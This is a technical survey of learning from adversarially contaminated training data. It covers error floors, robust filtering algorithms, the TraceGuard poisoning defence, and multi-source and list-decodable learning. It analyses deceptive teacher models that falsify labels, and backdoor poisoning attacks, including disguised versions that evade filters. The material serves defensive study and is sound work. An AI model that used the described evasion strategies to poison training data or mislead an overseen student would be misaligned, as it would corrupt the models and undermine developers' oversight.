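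With ε = 10 per cent, p is 11.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 examples, the adversary supplies 100 and the other 900 are honest. Of the honest examples, 100 are v. The learner sees u labelled yes 800 times, v labelled yes 100 times, and v labelled no 100 times. It can work out that at least 100 examples are false and that they all concern v, but it cannot tell which ones they are.

More data or computing power would not help, because the proportions in the data would stay the same. An adversary that controls a larger share than it needs can submit honest examples with the surplus. The adversary also doesn't use its knowledge of earlier examples, so the floor is the same under Huber contamination. In practice, according to Kearns and Li, a developer who wants 90 per cent accuracy needs to keep the corrupted share below about 10 per cent.

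A learner can get arbitrarily close to this floor by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, but it may need a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that the number of examples must grow with the inverse square of the gap between the corrupted share and the maximum tolerable share. For a target error of 11.1 per cent, that maximum is 10 per cent. Raising the corrupted share from 9 per cent to 9.9 per cent shrinks the gap tenfold, so that part of the data requirement grows a hundredfold.

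### Choosing which examples to corrupt

A nasty-noise adversary can reverse the answers on honest examples of v, so it does not have to add any of its own. Suppose v now makes up 20 per cent of the honest data and the adversary can corrupt 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 honest examples, 200 are v, and the adversary reverses 100 of them. The learner then sees u with yes 800 times, v with yes 100 times, and v with no 100 times.

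These are the same 1,000 examples as before, but v is now 20 per cent of the real questions, so a wrong decision about it produces a 20 per cent error rate. Bshouty and colleagues used this argument to prove that the error floor under nasty noise is 2ε, and the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples again comes close to it. A developer cannot determine this floor from the data, because it depends on what the adversary was able to do.

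The adversary in this argument changes only labels, so a deceptive teacher can do the same. The teacher could more simply falsify every answer on a topic that makes up 10 per cent of the questions. The false labels would not contradict each other, so a student that believes consistent labels would get the whole topic wrong. Reversing half the answers on a topic twice the size gives the teacher an even chance of causing a 20 per cent error, while falsifying the whole smaller topic makes a 10 per cent error nearly certain and leaves less evidence.

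Learning breaks down when the error floor reaches 50 per cent. The floor under malicious noise, ε/(1 − ε), reaches that level when the adversary controls a third of the examples, and the floor under nasty noise, 2ε, does so when it controls a quarter.

### Models that hedge

Both floors assume that the model always gives the same answer for a given input. A model that answers v with yes half the time and no the other half is wrong only half the time in either world. The two-worlds example therefore shows that the floor does not hold for randomised predictions, although Kearns and Li remarked in passing that their results also cover them.

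*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that the exact error floors for randomised predictions are half of ε/(1 − ε) for malicious noise, 1.5ε for nasty noise, and ε when a nasty adversary can change only labels. A learner that knows the true mix of questions can also reach ε under full nasty noise, because it can notice when some kind of question is more common in the data than it should be, a sign that the adversary has been adding examples there. A large enough set of trustworthy questions, even without answers, can replace this knowledge.

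| Contamination model | Supplier it fits | Floor if the model commits | At ε = 10% | At ε = 10% if it hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Careless rater | None | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious classification noise | Saboteur on randomly assigned tasks | None | 0% | 0% |
| Huber contamination, malicious noise | Website or firm that writes whole examples | ε/(1 − ε) | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Nasty classification noise | Deceptive teacher | 2ε | 20% | 10% |
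| Nasty noise | Insider who edits the finished data | 2ε | 20% | 15%, or 10% with trusted questions |

The lower figures are probably the relevant ones for most language-model training. Blanc shows that when no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data, a model that commits to an answer can do about as well as one that hedges, because it can settle the coin toss separately for each input and the errors average out. Few questions in a large training set recur word for word often enough to prevent this. However, such a model has still learned nothing about v.

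### Does it help to hide the data?

An oblivious adversary chooses its corruptions before anyone draws the sample, while an adaptive adversary chooses them after seeing it. For some methods, this difference determines whether the attack works. In a toy example from Blanc and colleagues, a program receives the results of fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, and accepts them if the number of ones is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can hardly affect the outcome when the sample is large. An adaptive adversary can count the ones and get either result by changing at most 50 values.

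Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that a developer can always remove this advantage by collecting more data than the method needs and running the method on a random subset. Even an adversary that has studied all the data cannot know which subset the developer will use, so it cannot tailor its corruptions to the exact sample. In the coin example, it cannot control how many ones end up in the subset.

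In the proof, the size of the pool grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, which for 1,000 examples is a trillion. The theorem therefore shows what is possible in principle, although Blanc and Valiant do recommend that practitioners try subsampling. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. One of their tasks is to estimate how many different values, up to m, a source produces when an adversary can delete part of the sample. This takes roughly √m examples against an oblivious adversary and roughly m against an adaptive one.

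Blanc and Valiant also conclude that keeping a dataset private adds little robustness. Their theorem is only about whether the adversary knows the sample. Both kinds of adversary may know the method, including any filter. Keeping calibration answers out of a supplier's reach is a different precaution, because it limits what the supplier can change.

### When removal is decisive

Nasty noise is strong partly because the adversary sees the sample. The adversary can also choose which honest examples to remove, which a malicious adversary cannot do. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this second ability strengthens the adversary when the learner must run in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

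It adds little if the learner works for every possible distribution of inputs. Removing honest examples amounts to changing the distribution, and such a learner can cope with the new one. If its error under malicious noise is at most a, then under nasty noise a learner can achieve about

a(1 − ε) + ε

The first term is the error on the data the adversary left in place. The second is the error added if the learner is wrong about everything the adversary removed. When ε is 10 per cent and a is at its floor of 11.1 per cent, the sum is 20 per cent, which is the floor for nasty noise.

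The result is very different for learners designed for one known distribution. For any number r, however large, there is a problem that an efficient learner can solve accurately despite malicious noise at a certain rate. With nasty noise at 1/r of that rate, no efficient learner gets even 51 per cent of the answers right.

In their construction, some questions repeatedly reveal the bits of a codeword, which determines a secret key. The answers to the remaining questions look random to anyone without that key. A malicious adversary can add false statements about a bit but cannot remove the true ones. The learner detects the contradiction, treats the bit as missing, and uses an error-correcting code to narrow the codeword down to a few candidates, which it can test on the remaining questions. A nasty adversary replaces the true statements, so the learner gets the wrong bit and cannot detect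 the error. The researchers chose a code whose codewords contain few 1s, so the adversary can change every 1 to a 0 by corrupting only a small share of the data. All codewords then look the same to the learner, and it cannot tell which one determines the key.

The problem is artificial, and the researchers leave open whether any natural problem behaves like this. But the mechanism matters for filters because it shows that contradictory labels are useful evidence. Some learners discard that evidence, treating a yes and a no for the same input as if neither had arrived. For these learners, the gap is at most a factor of two. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate ε, an efficient learner exists that tolerates nasty noise at nearly ε/2. The gap is smaller partly because these learners cannot fully exploit a malicious adversary's weakness.

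The large gap depends on the unproved assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems difficult. benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that essentially nobody has proved any such problem to be hard.

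Two results from late 2026 bear on the assumption that one-way functions exist, but neither refutes it. Anthropic and OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler proof. One-way functions need only resist algorithms that run in polynomial time, and a running time can be well short of exponential and still far beyond polynomial. Anthropic also found an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the puzzles meant to protect data from quantum computers, which *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes. This affects particular candidates for one-way functions, but the assumption requires only that some one-way function exists.

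So the assumption still stands, though with less support than a year earlier. If it were false, the proof of the large gap would fail. The floors of ε/(1 − ε) and 2ε would remain, since their proofs use no cryptography.

### A filter is part of the learning method

A trust filter and the training that follows it together take in data and produce a model, so they count as a single learning method and the floors still apply. In the case with 1,000 examples, a filter that sees only those examples must treat v the same way in both worlds. If it keeps u and the yes answers to v, its purity is 100 per cent in the first world and 88.9 per cent in the second, where the student gets every v wrong.

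The filter could instead drop every answer to v. Purity is then 100 per cent in both worlds, but the student has no labels for v and answers it as it did before. It may still be wrong on 11.1 per cent of questions, so perfect purity does not guarantee an error rate below the floor.

A filter can also raise the student's error floor. In the earlier example, an adversary supplied 1 per cent of the pool but 5.9 per cent of the training set, because all its labels passed. The floor for malicious noise at 1 per cent is about 1 per cent. For a student that has only the retained labels, the floor is 6.3 per cent, at least on the kinds of questions the filter keeps.

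Filters that learn only from examples of acceptable data deserve particular caution. Mallen and colleagues tested one such detector that learned from clean examples, but a developer's examples might be corrupted. Kearns and Li studied rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have particular values. With n features and a target error of α, a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate a corrupted share of less than α/(n − 1). For 20 features and a target of 10 per cent, that is about 0.5 per cent, while the general limit for learners that see both positive and negative examples is 9.1 per cent. Without negative examples, an adversary needs to present only a few forbidden cases as positive to make them look like rare cases that the rule allows.

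To get below the floor, a filter needs information from outside the contaminated sample that differs between the two worlds. One verified answer to v would be enough. The filter of Uzunoğlu and colleagues has outside information because it learned from other questions with known answers. That helps with v only if true and false answers to v leave different traces in the activations and those traces resemble the ones the filter learned to recognise. Records of who supplied each example can also help if the false answers come from a few accounts.

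A model's earlier training can also break the tie by making one of the two worlds implausible from the start. This is least likely for questions that no trusted person or model can answer, which are the questions where a developer most needs a weak teacher's labels.

All these floors concern average error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that the classic work considers adversaries who want to raise the overall error rate rather than cause mistakes on chosen cases. An adversary who targets a single question needs only enough false answers to match the true ones. If one example in 10,000 asks that question, a million examples contain about 100 true answers to it, so about 100 false ones are enough. The model's answer to that question is then no better than a guess, although the average error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points.

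## How does a filter with a proven guarantee limit what corrupted data can do?

No filter can get below the error floors without outside information, but some filters from robust statistics provably keep the error close to those floors. They estimate an average from data of which an adversary controls a limited share. They work because, as *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains, corrupted points that resemble the honest ones can bias the estimate only slightly, so an adversary who wants to bias it more has to supply points that look different.

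Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, called its gradient, and training follows the average push. A robust way to estimate an average can therefore serve as a building block for many kinds of learning, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows. A "point" below can be any list of numbers that describes an example, such as its gradient or a teacher's activations.

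### Points that look normal one at a time

Suppose each honest point is a list of 10,000 numbers that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The squares of those numbers add up to about 10,000, so honest points lie about 100 units from the true average. An adversary supplies 4 per cent of the points and sets every number in them to 1. None of these numbers is unusual, and each corrupted point is also exactly 100 units from the true average. A filter that checks points individually for odd values or odd distances would accept them all. Yet the corrupted points shift the mean of each number by 0.04, which over 10,000 numbers moves the overall mean a distance of 4 units.

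Taking the median of each number separately doesn't help, because each median moves by only about 0.05 but the combined shift is 5.2 units. The Tukey median, a better generalisation, uses the data from every direction at once, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently in general. Before *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016), the fraction of corrupted points that known efficient methods could tolerate shrank as the lists got longer.

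The corrupted points can be detected because they all lie in the same direction. A point's projection onto a direction is how far along that direction it lies. In the direction where all the numbers increase together, the honest points' projections still have a standard deviation of 1, while every corrupted point has a projection of 100.

The adversary could instead scatter its points in random directions. They might then be impossible to tell from honest points, but their effects would mostly cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a filter only has to catch the outliers that affect the estimate. It can therefore miss the others without weakening the guarantee.

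### What it costs to move the average

Consider a single direction in which the honest points have standard deviation s. An adversary picks a random fraction ε of the points and moves them all by a distance R in that direction. The overall mean shifts by D = εR. The data now consist of two groups whose centres are R apart, which adds ε(1 − ε)R² to the variance. Substituting R = D/ε gives

extra variance = D²(1 − ε)/ε

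With s = 1, ε = 4 per cent and R = 5, the mean moves by 0.2 and the variance rises by 0.96, from 1 to 1.96. Moving the mean twice as far with the same number of points would add four times as much variance.

Suppose a filter raises an alarm when the extra variance exceeds s². The largest shift that escapes it is then

D = s√(ε/(1 − ε))

which is close to s√ε when ε is small.

| Adversarial fraction of examples | Largest shift that escapes | Distance each corrupted point moves |
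|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10s | 10.1s |
| 4% | 0.20s | 5.1s |
| 10% | 0.33s | 3.3s |
| 25% | 0.58s | 2.3s |

A smaller group can place its points further out without triggering the filter, but it still moves the mean less. The formula does not depend on the length of the lists. In the example with 10,000 numbers, the shift of 4 units adds 384 to the variance in a direction where honest data have a variance of 1.

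### The filtering algorithm

The remaining problem is to find the right direction. The simplest algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes that honest points follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. It takes ε as an input and works as follows:

1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together.
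3. Find the direction of greatest variance, a standard calculation on that matrix.
4. If the variance in that direction is within the range that honest data could produce, stop and report the mean.
5. Otherwise, project all the points onto that direction, remove those that lie too far out, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 provides the guarantee. If the variance looks normal even in the direction where it is greatest, the remaining corrupted points cannot move the mean far in any direction. This holds even though the algorithm has not identified which points those are.

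Course notes from the University of Washington give a version of this bound with explicit constants. If the honest variance is at most 2 in every direction and the largest variance in the filtered data is λ, the mean after filtering is within (2√ε + √(ελ))/(1 − ε) of the honest sample's mean. With ε = 4 per cent and λ = 1.96, the bound is 0.71. The actual shift in the example was 0.2, but the bound also covers cases where the adversary or the filter has removed honest points.

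### Why it removes more corrupted points than honest ones

Step 5 inevitably removes some honest points, so the proof has to show that it removes more corrupted ones. For normally distributed data, the developer knows roughly how many honest points should lie beyond any given distance. In Diakonikolas and Kane's version, the filter looks for a distance beyond which there are more than four times as many points as the honest limit allows, so most of the points it removes must be corrupted. Such a distance always exists when the alarm goes off, because if the counts stayed near the honest limit at every distance, the variance would stay near its honest limit too.

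If an adversary moves 40 of 1,000 honest points by five units, about 38 of the 40 points furthest from the mean will be corrupted. Removing those 40 points discards about two honest ones and reduces the shift in the mean from 0.2 to about 0.01.

Filtering is harder when the developer knows only an upper limit on the variance of the honest data. The honest data may then contain outliers too, and a fixed cut-off might remove mostly those. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, solve this by choosing the cut-off at random.

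In one version, the filter scores the most extreme fraction ε of the points by their squared distance from the mean in the suspicious direction, and gives the rest a score of zero. It then picks a cut-off uniformly at random between zero and the highest score and removes every point above it. Each point's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score, and the expected number of points removed from any group is proportional to the group's total score. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that when the variance is far enough above the honest limit, the corrupted points have at least half of the total score. Each round therefore removes, on average, at least as many corrupted points as honest ones. Since only a fraction ε of the points are corrupted, the honest points removed should also come to no more than about ε of the data.

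### How good the guarantee is

When the developer knows only that the honest data's standard deviation is at most s, the filter's error is at most a constant times s√ε. For normal data with known variance, the error is at most a constant times ε√(ln(1/ε)). If both constants were 1, these limits would be 0.2 and 0.07 at ε = 4 per cent and s = 1. The second limit is smaller because a developer who knows the honest variance exactly can set the alarm much closer to it.

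No other method could improve on s√ε by more than a constant factor, for the same kind of reason as the earlier error floors. Suppose 96 per cent of the points are at zero and 4 per cent are at five. If no points are corrupted, the true mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.96, which is within the limit of 1. If the adversary supplied the points at five, the true mean is zero. The data are identical in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.1 in one of them.

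In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues reported that a direct implementation of their earlier filter often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. After they tuned the thresholds, its error on artificial data with hundreds of dimensions was almost the same as ordinary sampling error, while the errors of older methods grew with the dimension. They also tested the filter on genetic data from Europeans, which a standard analysis turns into a recognisable map of Europe. A few corrupted samples distorted the map completely, and the filter restored it.

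### What the proof needs

The proof requires a limit, s, on how much honest data vary. If a dataset mixes poems with computer programs, honest data may vary widely in the direction that separates them, and the developer then has to set the alarm higher. With s = 3 instead of 1, an adversary with 4 per cent of the points can move the mean by 0.6 without detection. If the limit is too low, the filter may remove an honest minority. The developer can't simply measure s on the contaminated data, because the adversary's points would inflate it.

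A limit on ε is also necessary. If the adversary has 16 per cent of the points instead of 4, it can move the mean about twice as far, by 0.44s. With half the points, it can submit a shifted copy of the honest data, and as Charikar and colleagues note, nothing in the data shows which copy is real. The relevant ε is the adversary's share of the data that reaches this filter. In the earlier example, a trust filter that passed every adversarial label raised that share from 1 to 5.9 per cent. Running a variance check after the trust filter instead of before it would raise the undetectable shift from 0.10s to 0.25s.

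Finally, the guarantee only limits harm that works by shifting the quantity the filter estimates. A deceptive teacher's false labels, for example, don't change the average question. To catch them, the points would have to include something that depends on the labels, such as gradients. Even then, the model's behaviour can change on a few rare inputs while the average gradient barely changes.

The method also needs a lot of data for large models. For lists of d numbers, the sample size has to grow roughly in proportion to d/ε for the s√ε guarantee and d/ε² for the stronger one. With 10,000 numbers and ε = 4 per cent, the two guarantees require 250,000 and 6.25 million examples respectively, before constants and logarithmic factors. A large language model's gradient contains billions of numbers, so a developer would have to compress it first, and the guarantee would cover only the information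 kept after compression.

### What a trust score lacks

With a learned trust score, passing the filter does not similarly limit how harmful a label can be, because the score is calculated without considering the label's effect on the student. An adversary can therefore make its labels more harmful to the student without necessarily lowering their trust scores, whereas moving the mean further requires increasing the variance. The calibration bound limits only the number of wrong labels, so it does not limit the harm they do.

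In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of filters for image–text data, including learned ones. These filters mostly judge each example separately, while a poisoning attack depends on the combined effect of many examples. To test this, they weakened five attacks without changing the number of poisoned examples. The weakest versions succeeded 8 to 10 per cent of the time and the full versions 70 to 100 per cent. Even for the full versions, a standard learned score for how well a caption fits its image flagged at most 13 per cent of poisoned examples, at a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of clean ones. Measures of how examples relate to each other moved further from their normal values as the attacks grew stronger, although the most useful measure varied by attack.

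### TraceGuard

TraceGuard is an attempt to use the connection between influence and visibility in a practical filter. Li and colleagues start from what a poisoned set has to achieve. Suppose an attack must increase some measure of the target behaviour by at least κ, that poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the data, and that they share m patterns, such as a repeated phrase. To a first approximation, at least one pattern must then have an influence of

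I ≥ (κ − r) / (εm)

where r is the most that effects outside the approximation could contribute. Halving ε doubles the influence required, much as halving the number of corrupted points doubles the distance each must move to shift the mean equally far.

From there the reasoning becomes empirical. Measuring influence directly would require knowing which examples are poisoned and training the model, so TraceGuard uses publicly available image and text encoders to compute six indirect signs from the data. Two of these features measure whether examples with similar images also have similar texts, and whether those with similar texts have similar images. Two others measure how much an example's neighbours by image differ from its neighbours by text. The last two measure how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes the text more like the texts of similar images. Li and colleagues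 say that their derivation does not guarantee that these features separate poisoned from clean examples.

The filter combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them put each example in the top 10 per cent. It then looks for a group with much higher counts than the rest. It can extend this group to other examples that share an uncommon phrase, or narrow it to a small set whose feature values are well above the next highest. Which examples it removes and how many depend on the dataset, so the developer does not have to supply ε.

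Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9 per cent of the poisoned examples and 23 per cent of the clean ones. In models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack's success measure was at most 1 per cent in 13 configurations and at most 10 per cent in 17, though two of those 17 attacks had been below 10 per cent without any defence. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, the success rate was 4 per cent with TraceGuard and 89 per cent when the same number of examples was removed at random, so training on less data does not alone explain the results.

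High detection rates did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91 per cent of the poisoned examples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate went from 93 to 94 per cent. In a separate run, removing only the poisoned examples TraceGuard had detected reduced success from 81 to 79 per cent, while removing all of them reduced it to 1.6 per cent. The missed 9 per cent were evidently enough for the attack to succeed. TraceGuard has no guarantee like the variance-based filter's, which covers whatever corrupted points that filter leaves behind.

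Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked and disguised their examples accordingly. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Poisoned examples removed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++, original | 100 | 87.4 | 4.2 |
| BadCLIP++, images and text disguised | 1 | 8.1 | 10.2 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor, original | 100 | 26.5 | 1.6 |
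| Text-Guided Backdoor, text disguised | 12.7 | 33.9 | 16.5 |

The disguise that got BadCLIP++ past the filter also ruined the attack, as the theory would suggest. The Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample, because its disguised version evaded the filter and still worked. Its success rate appeared to rise from 26.5 to 33.9 per cent, though this may be chance because results varied widely between runs. There is no sign that evading the filter weakened the attack.

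The filter's performance also depended on conditions that an overseer might not control. Detection of BadCLIP++ fell from 100 to 1 per cent with a different image and text encoder. When one dataset contained four attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90 per cent of the poisoned examples from three of them but fewer than 1 per cent of those from BadCLIP++. In tests that varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, TraceGuard missed every poisoned example at all four non-zero rates below 5 per cent, although in the main experiment it caught them all when they made up only about 0.3 per cent of a different dataset. A smaller poisoned set may need more influence per example, but that evidently does not make it reliably easier to find with these features.

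TraceGuard also removes examples from datasets that contain no corrupted data. It discarded 5 to 10 per cent of the examples in clean single-source datasets and 20 per cent of those in a clean mixture of several sources. One source in that mixture lost 41 per cent of its examples and another lost less than 6 per cent, although both had contributed the same number.

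## What is gained by knowing each source and checking a few items by hand?

The error floors and filters described so far treat the training data as one pool. But developers usually know which firm, website or rater supplied each example, and they can have someone they trust check a few examples by hand. Knowing who supplied what can remove the error floor altogether if most sources are honest, and a small amount of verified data can make learning possible even when most are dishonest.

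### When most sources are honest

Suppose that several sources each supply the same number of examples, and that an adversary controls fewer than half of the sources. The adversary sees all the honest data, knows how the learner works, and can submit anything. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that the learner's error rate still approaches that of the best rule it could have learned as each source supplies more data.

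Their method starts with a filter that accepts or rejects whole sources:

1. For every pair of sources, compute the discrepancy. Any given rule has one error rate on the first source's examples and another on the second's, and the discrepancy is the largest such difference that any rule produces.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy with at least half of the other sources is below a threshold.
3. Merge the data from the trusted sources and train on it in the usual way.

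The threshold depends on s(m), the largest gap that chance is likely to create between a rule's error rate on m honest examples and its true error rate. Every honest source is within s(m) of the truth, so any two are within 2s(m) of each other, and all of them pass. A corrupted source passes only if it is within 2s(m) of at least half of the other sources. Since fewer than half of all sources are corrupt, at least one of those it matches is honest, so the corrupted source is within 3s(m) of the truth for every rule. Passing this filter therefore limits how much harm a source can do, which a high trust score does not.

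If k sources are honest and the adversarial fraction of sources is ε, the excess error is, with high probability, at most

2s(km) + 6εs(m)

The first term is the sampling error of a learner that had only the honest data. The second term comes from corrupted sources that passed. Each can distort a rule's measured error rate by 3s(m), and together they make up at most a fraction ε of the trusted data, so the total distortion is at most 3εs(m). The second term is twice this amount because the corrupted sources can make a bad rule look better and the best rule look worse at the same time.

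Suppose one of ten sources is corrupt and s(m) = 0.02. If s is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, the nine honest sources together have s(9m) = 0.0067. The bound is then 0.0133 + 0.012, or about 2.5 per cent. An adversary that could instead pick any 10 per cent of a pool of examples would force an error of 20 per cent.

| Corrupt sources out of ten | Bound on excess error | Bound with 100 times the data per source | Floor if the adversary picks the same share of pooled examples |
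|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 20% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0.38% | 40% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.51% | 50% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 0.64% | 50% |

An honest source that trained only on its own data would have a bound of 2s(m), or 4 per cent. It therefore gains from sharing data even if two of the ten sources are corrupt. The learner doesn't need to know how many sources are corrupt.

The proof ignores how much computation the method needs. Finding the rule on which two sources differ most means searching through every rule the student could learn, which nobody can do exactly for a neural network. A large network can also fit almost any set of labels, so s(m) may be too large for the bound to be informative. The result is more relevant when the student is simple, or when the developer trains only a small part of a large model.

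### Why the sources have to stay separate

Developers commonly merge all their data before cleaning it. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that this restores a floor on error that more data cannot remove, even against an adversary confined to a fixed set of sources. For any learner that merges first, there is a case where the error exceeds ε/(8(1 − ε)) more than 5 per cent of the time, where ε is the share of corrupt sources. With one corrupt source in ten, this floor is 1.4 per cent. It is a fairer comparison for the separate-source bound than the 20 per cent floor, which assumes a stronger adversary. The separate-source bound starts at 2.5 per cent but falls below 1.4 per cent once each source supplies about three and a half times as much data.

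Merging sources discards information that a filter could use to reject false answers. Suppose the earlier pool of 1,000 examples, with 100 yes and 100 no answers to the question v, came from ten sources of 100 examples each. Nine sources each contain about 11 copies of v, all with the same answer. The tenth contains only copies of v, all with the opposite answer, so the filter rejects it. If the tenth source imitated the others' mix of questions to avoid rejection, it would supply only about 11 false answers against 100 true ones.

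Adding more sources does not make up for having too little data from each one. Suppose there are 1,000 sources with 100 examples each, and an adversary controls 100 of them. It picks a question so rare that only 100 of the 900 honest sources contain it, all with the true answer. It then makes its own 100 sources look exactly like those, except with the answer reversed. The developer sees 100 sources with the answer yes, 100 with the answer no, and 800 without the question. The proportions would be the same with a million sources if the adversary still controlled a tenth of them.

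The question in this example makes up about 0.12 per cent of the data, so the adversary can force an error of that size. If each source supplied four times as many examples, the same trick would work only for a question about a quarter as common. Konstantinov and colleagues prove a general lower limit of ε/(8m), which also depends on the amount of data per source, not the number of sources. If the same share of each group were corrupt, a developer would therefore be safer learning from ten suppliers with 100,000 examples each than from 100,000 raters with ten each.

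### When most of the data is corrupt

An adversary who controls half the data can defeat any single estimate with the shifted copy described earlier, so Charikar and colleagues relax the goal. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, and the guarantee is only that at least one is close to the truth. When the honest fraction of the data, α, is ½, a list of two may be enough.

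The list can be short because a candidate is plausible only if a fraction α of the data is arranged around it as honest data would be. If the candidates are far apart, these groups of data hardly overlap, so the list can hold only about 1/α candidates. When 20 per cent of the data is honest, the adversary can build about four convincing fakes, and the list has about five entries.

When estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues guarantee that one entry lies within a constant times s√(log(2/α)/α) of the true value, where s is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. With the constant set to 1 and α = 20 per cent, this distance is 3.4 standard deviations. The guarantee is coarse but still useful for data with thousands of dimensions, where a typical honest point is much further from the mean. For a simple linear classifier, they concede their bound is essentially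 vacuous.

To get from a list to one answer, the developer needs verified data. In what Charikar and colleagues call the semi-verified model, the developer has a large untrusted dataset and a few points known to come from the honest distribution. The number of verified points needed to choose from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose one of five entries is always right and each of the others is wrong on at least 10 per cent of questions. A wrong entry passes j random checks with probability at most 0.9^j, so after 42 checks the chance that any of the four has passed them all is below 5 per cent. For a list of 500, 88 checks are enough. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) gives the general form for a related problem, in which the number of checks is proportional to the logarithm of the list's length divided by the error the developer will accept.

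Checking only the questions on which the remaining entries disagree is faster, because every check then eliminates at least one entry. But this works only if the right entry and the checker are never wrong.

Conversely, if a few verified points would be enough to learn the answer, a developer who has none can guess which points are honest. With α = 20 per cent, three points drawn at random are all honest about once in 125 draws, so learning from each of several hundred such triples gives a list of answers that very probably contains a good one.

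### Longer lists and larger batches

No amount of checking makes the best entry on a list more accurate than it already is. Until recently, every known method for this problem produced lists whose best entry could be more than a standard deviation off. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can remove this limit when the honest data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. To bring one entry within a distance γ of the true mean, the list needs about

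L = exp(log²(1/α) / γ²)

entries, up to a constant in the exponent. They also prove that no method can manage with a substantially shorter list. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions. About log(L)/γ² verified points then pick out a good entry.

With constants set to 1, α = 25 per cent and γ = 0.5, the list has about 2,200 entries, and 31 verified points are enough to choose from it. A developer who ignored the untrusted data and averaged verified points in 10,000 dimensions would need about 40,000 of them for the same accuracy. The algorithm therefore greatly reduces human checking, but the amount of untrusted data it needs includes a term that grows exponentially with the list's length, L. Even a list of 2,200 entries would require far more data than anyone could collect, so for now the result shows only what is possible in principle.

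Knowing the sources makes some of these problems faster to solve. In linear regression, where the task is to learn how an outcome depends on several inputs, the best-known list methods for single examples take time that grows exponentially with a power of 1/α, and there is evidence that this is unavoidable. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, assume instead that each source supplies a small batch and that every example in an honest source's batch is honest. An earlier efficient method needed about 1/α examples per batch. Their method needs about 1/α^δ, for any fixed δ above zero, and returns a list of about 1/α entries, but it takes more computing as δ shrinks. If 1 per cent of sources are honest and δ is one half, each batch needs about 10 examples instead of 100, ignoring constant factors.

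*Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) notes another advantage, which is that a few extra examples from a source show which entry on the list fits that source best. This sorts the sources into groups, but the developer still needs verified data to find out which group is honest.

### A manager and a crowd of raters

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies the same idea to people who rate the quality of items. A fraction α of the raters is reliable. The rest may collude, know exactly how the reliable raters behave, and form a majority. Each rater scores a limited number of randomly assigned items. The manager also scores a few items, and wants to find the best fraction q of all items, for example the best 20 per cent.

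A rater can be reliable without matching the manager exactly, as long as they tend to agree when the manager would consider one item substantially better than another. With good-or-bad ratings, someone who agrees with the manager three times out of five can count as reliable. However, raters' errors must be independent, and the errors of Kohli's nine language-model judges clearly were not.

If the reliable raters agree on which items are best, they form a group containing a fraction α of the crowd, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. The manager could compare each large group's ratings with a few of their own and pick the group that matches best. But two raters in a big crowd will almost never have scored the same items, so the manager can't compare them directly. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore fill in a table of what each rater would have chosen, while limiting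 how many different patterns the table can contain. The reliable raters' rows all follow one pattern, which the method can recover even though most of the table starts out blank.

The manager then compares the rows with a random sample of personal ratings and averages the ones that agree best. If γ is the loss in average quality the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1, then up to constants and logarithmic factors each rater has to score

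1 / (qα³γ⁴)

items, and the manager has to score about

log(1/(αqγ)) / (qγ²)

When there are as many items as raters, neither the workload of each rater nor that of the manager depends on the size of the crowd. Each rater's workload stays the same because each new rater supplies about as many ratings as one new item needs. The manager's does too, because a larger crowd can still contain at most 1/α large groups.

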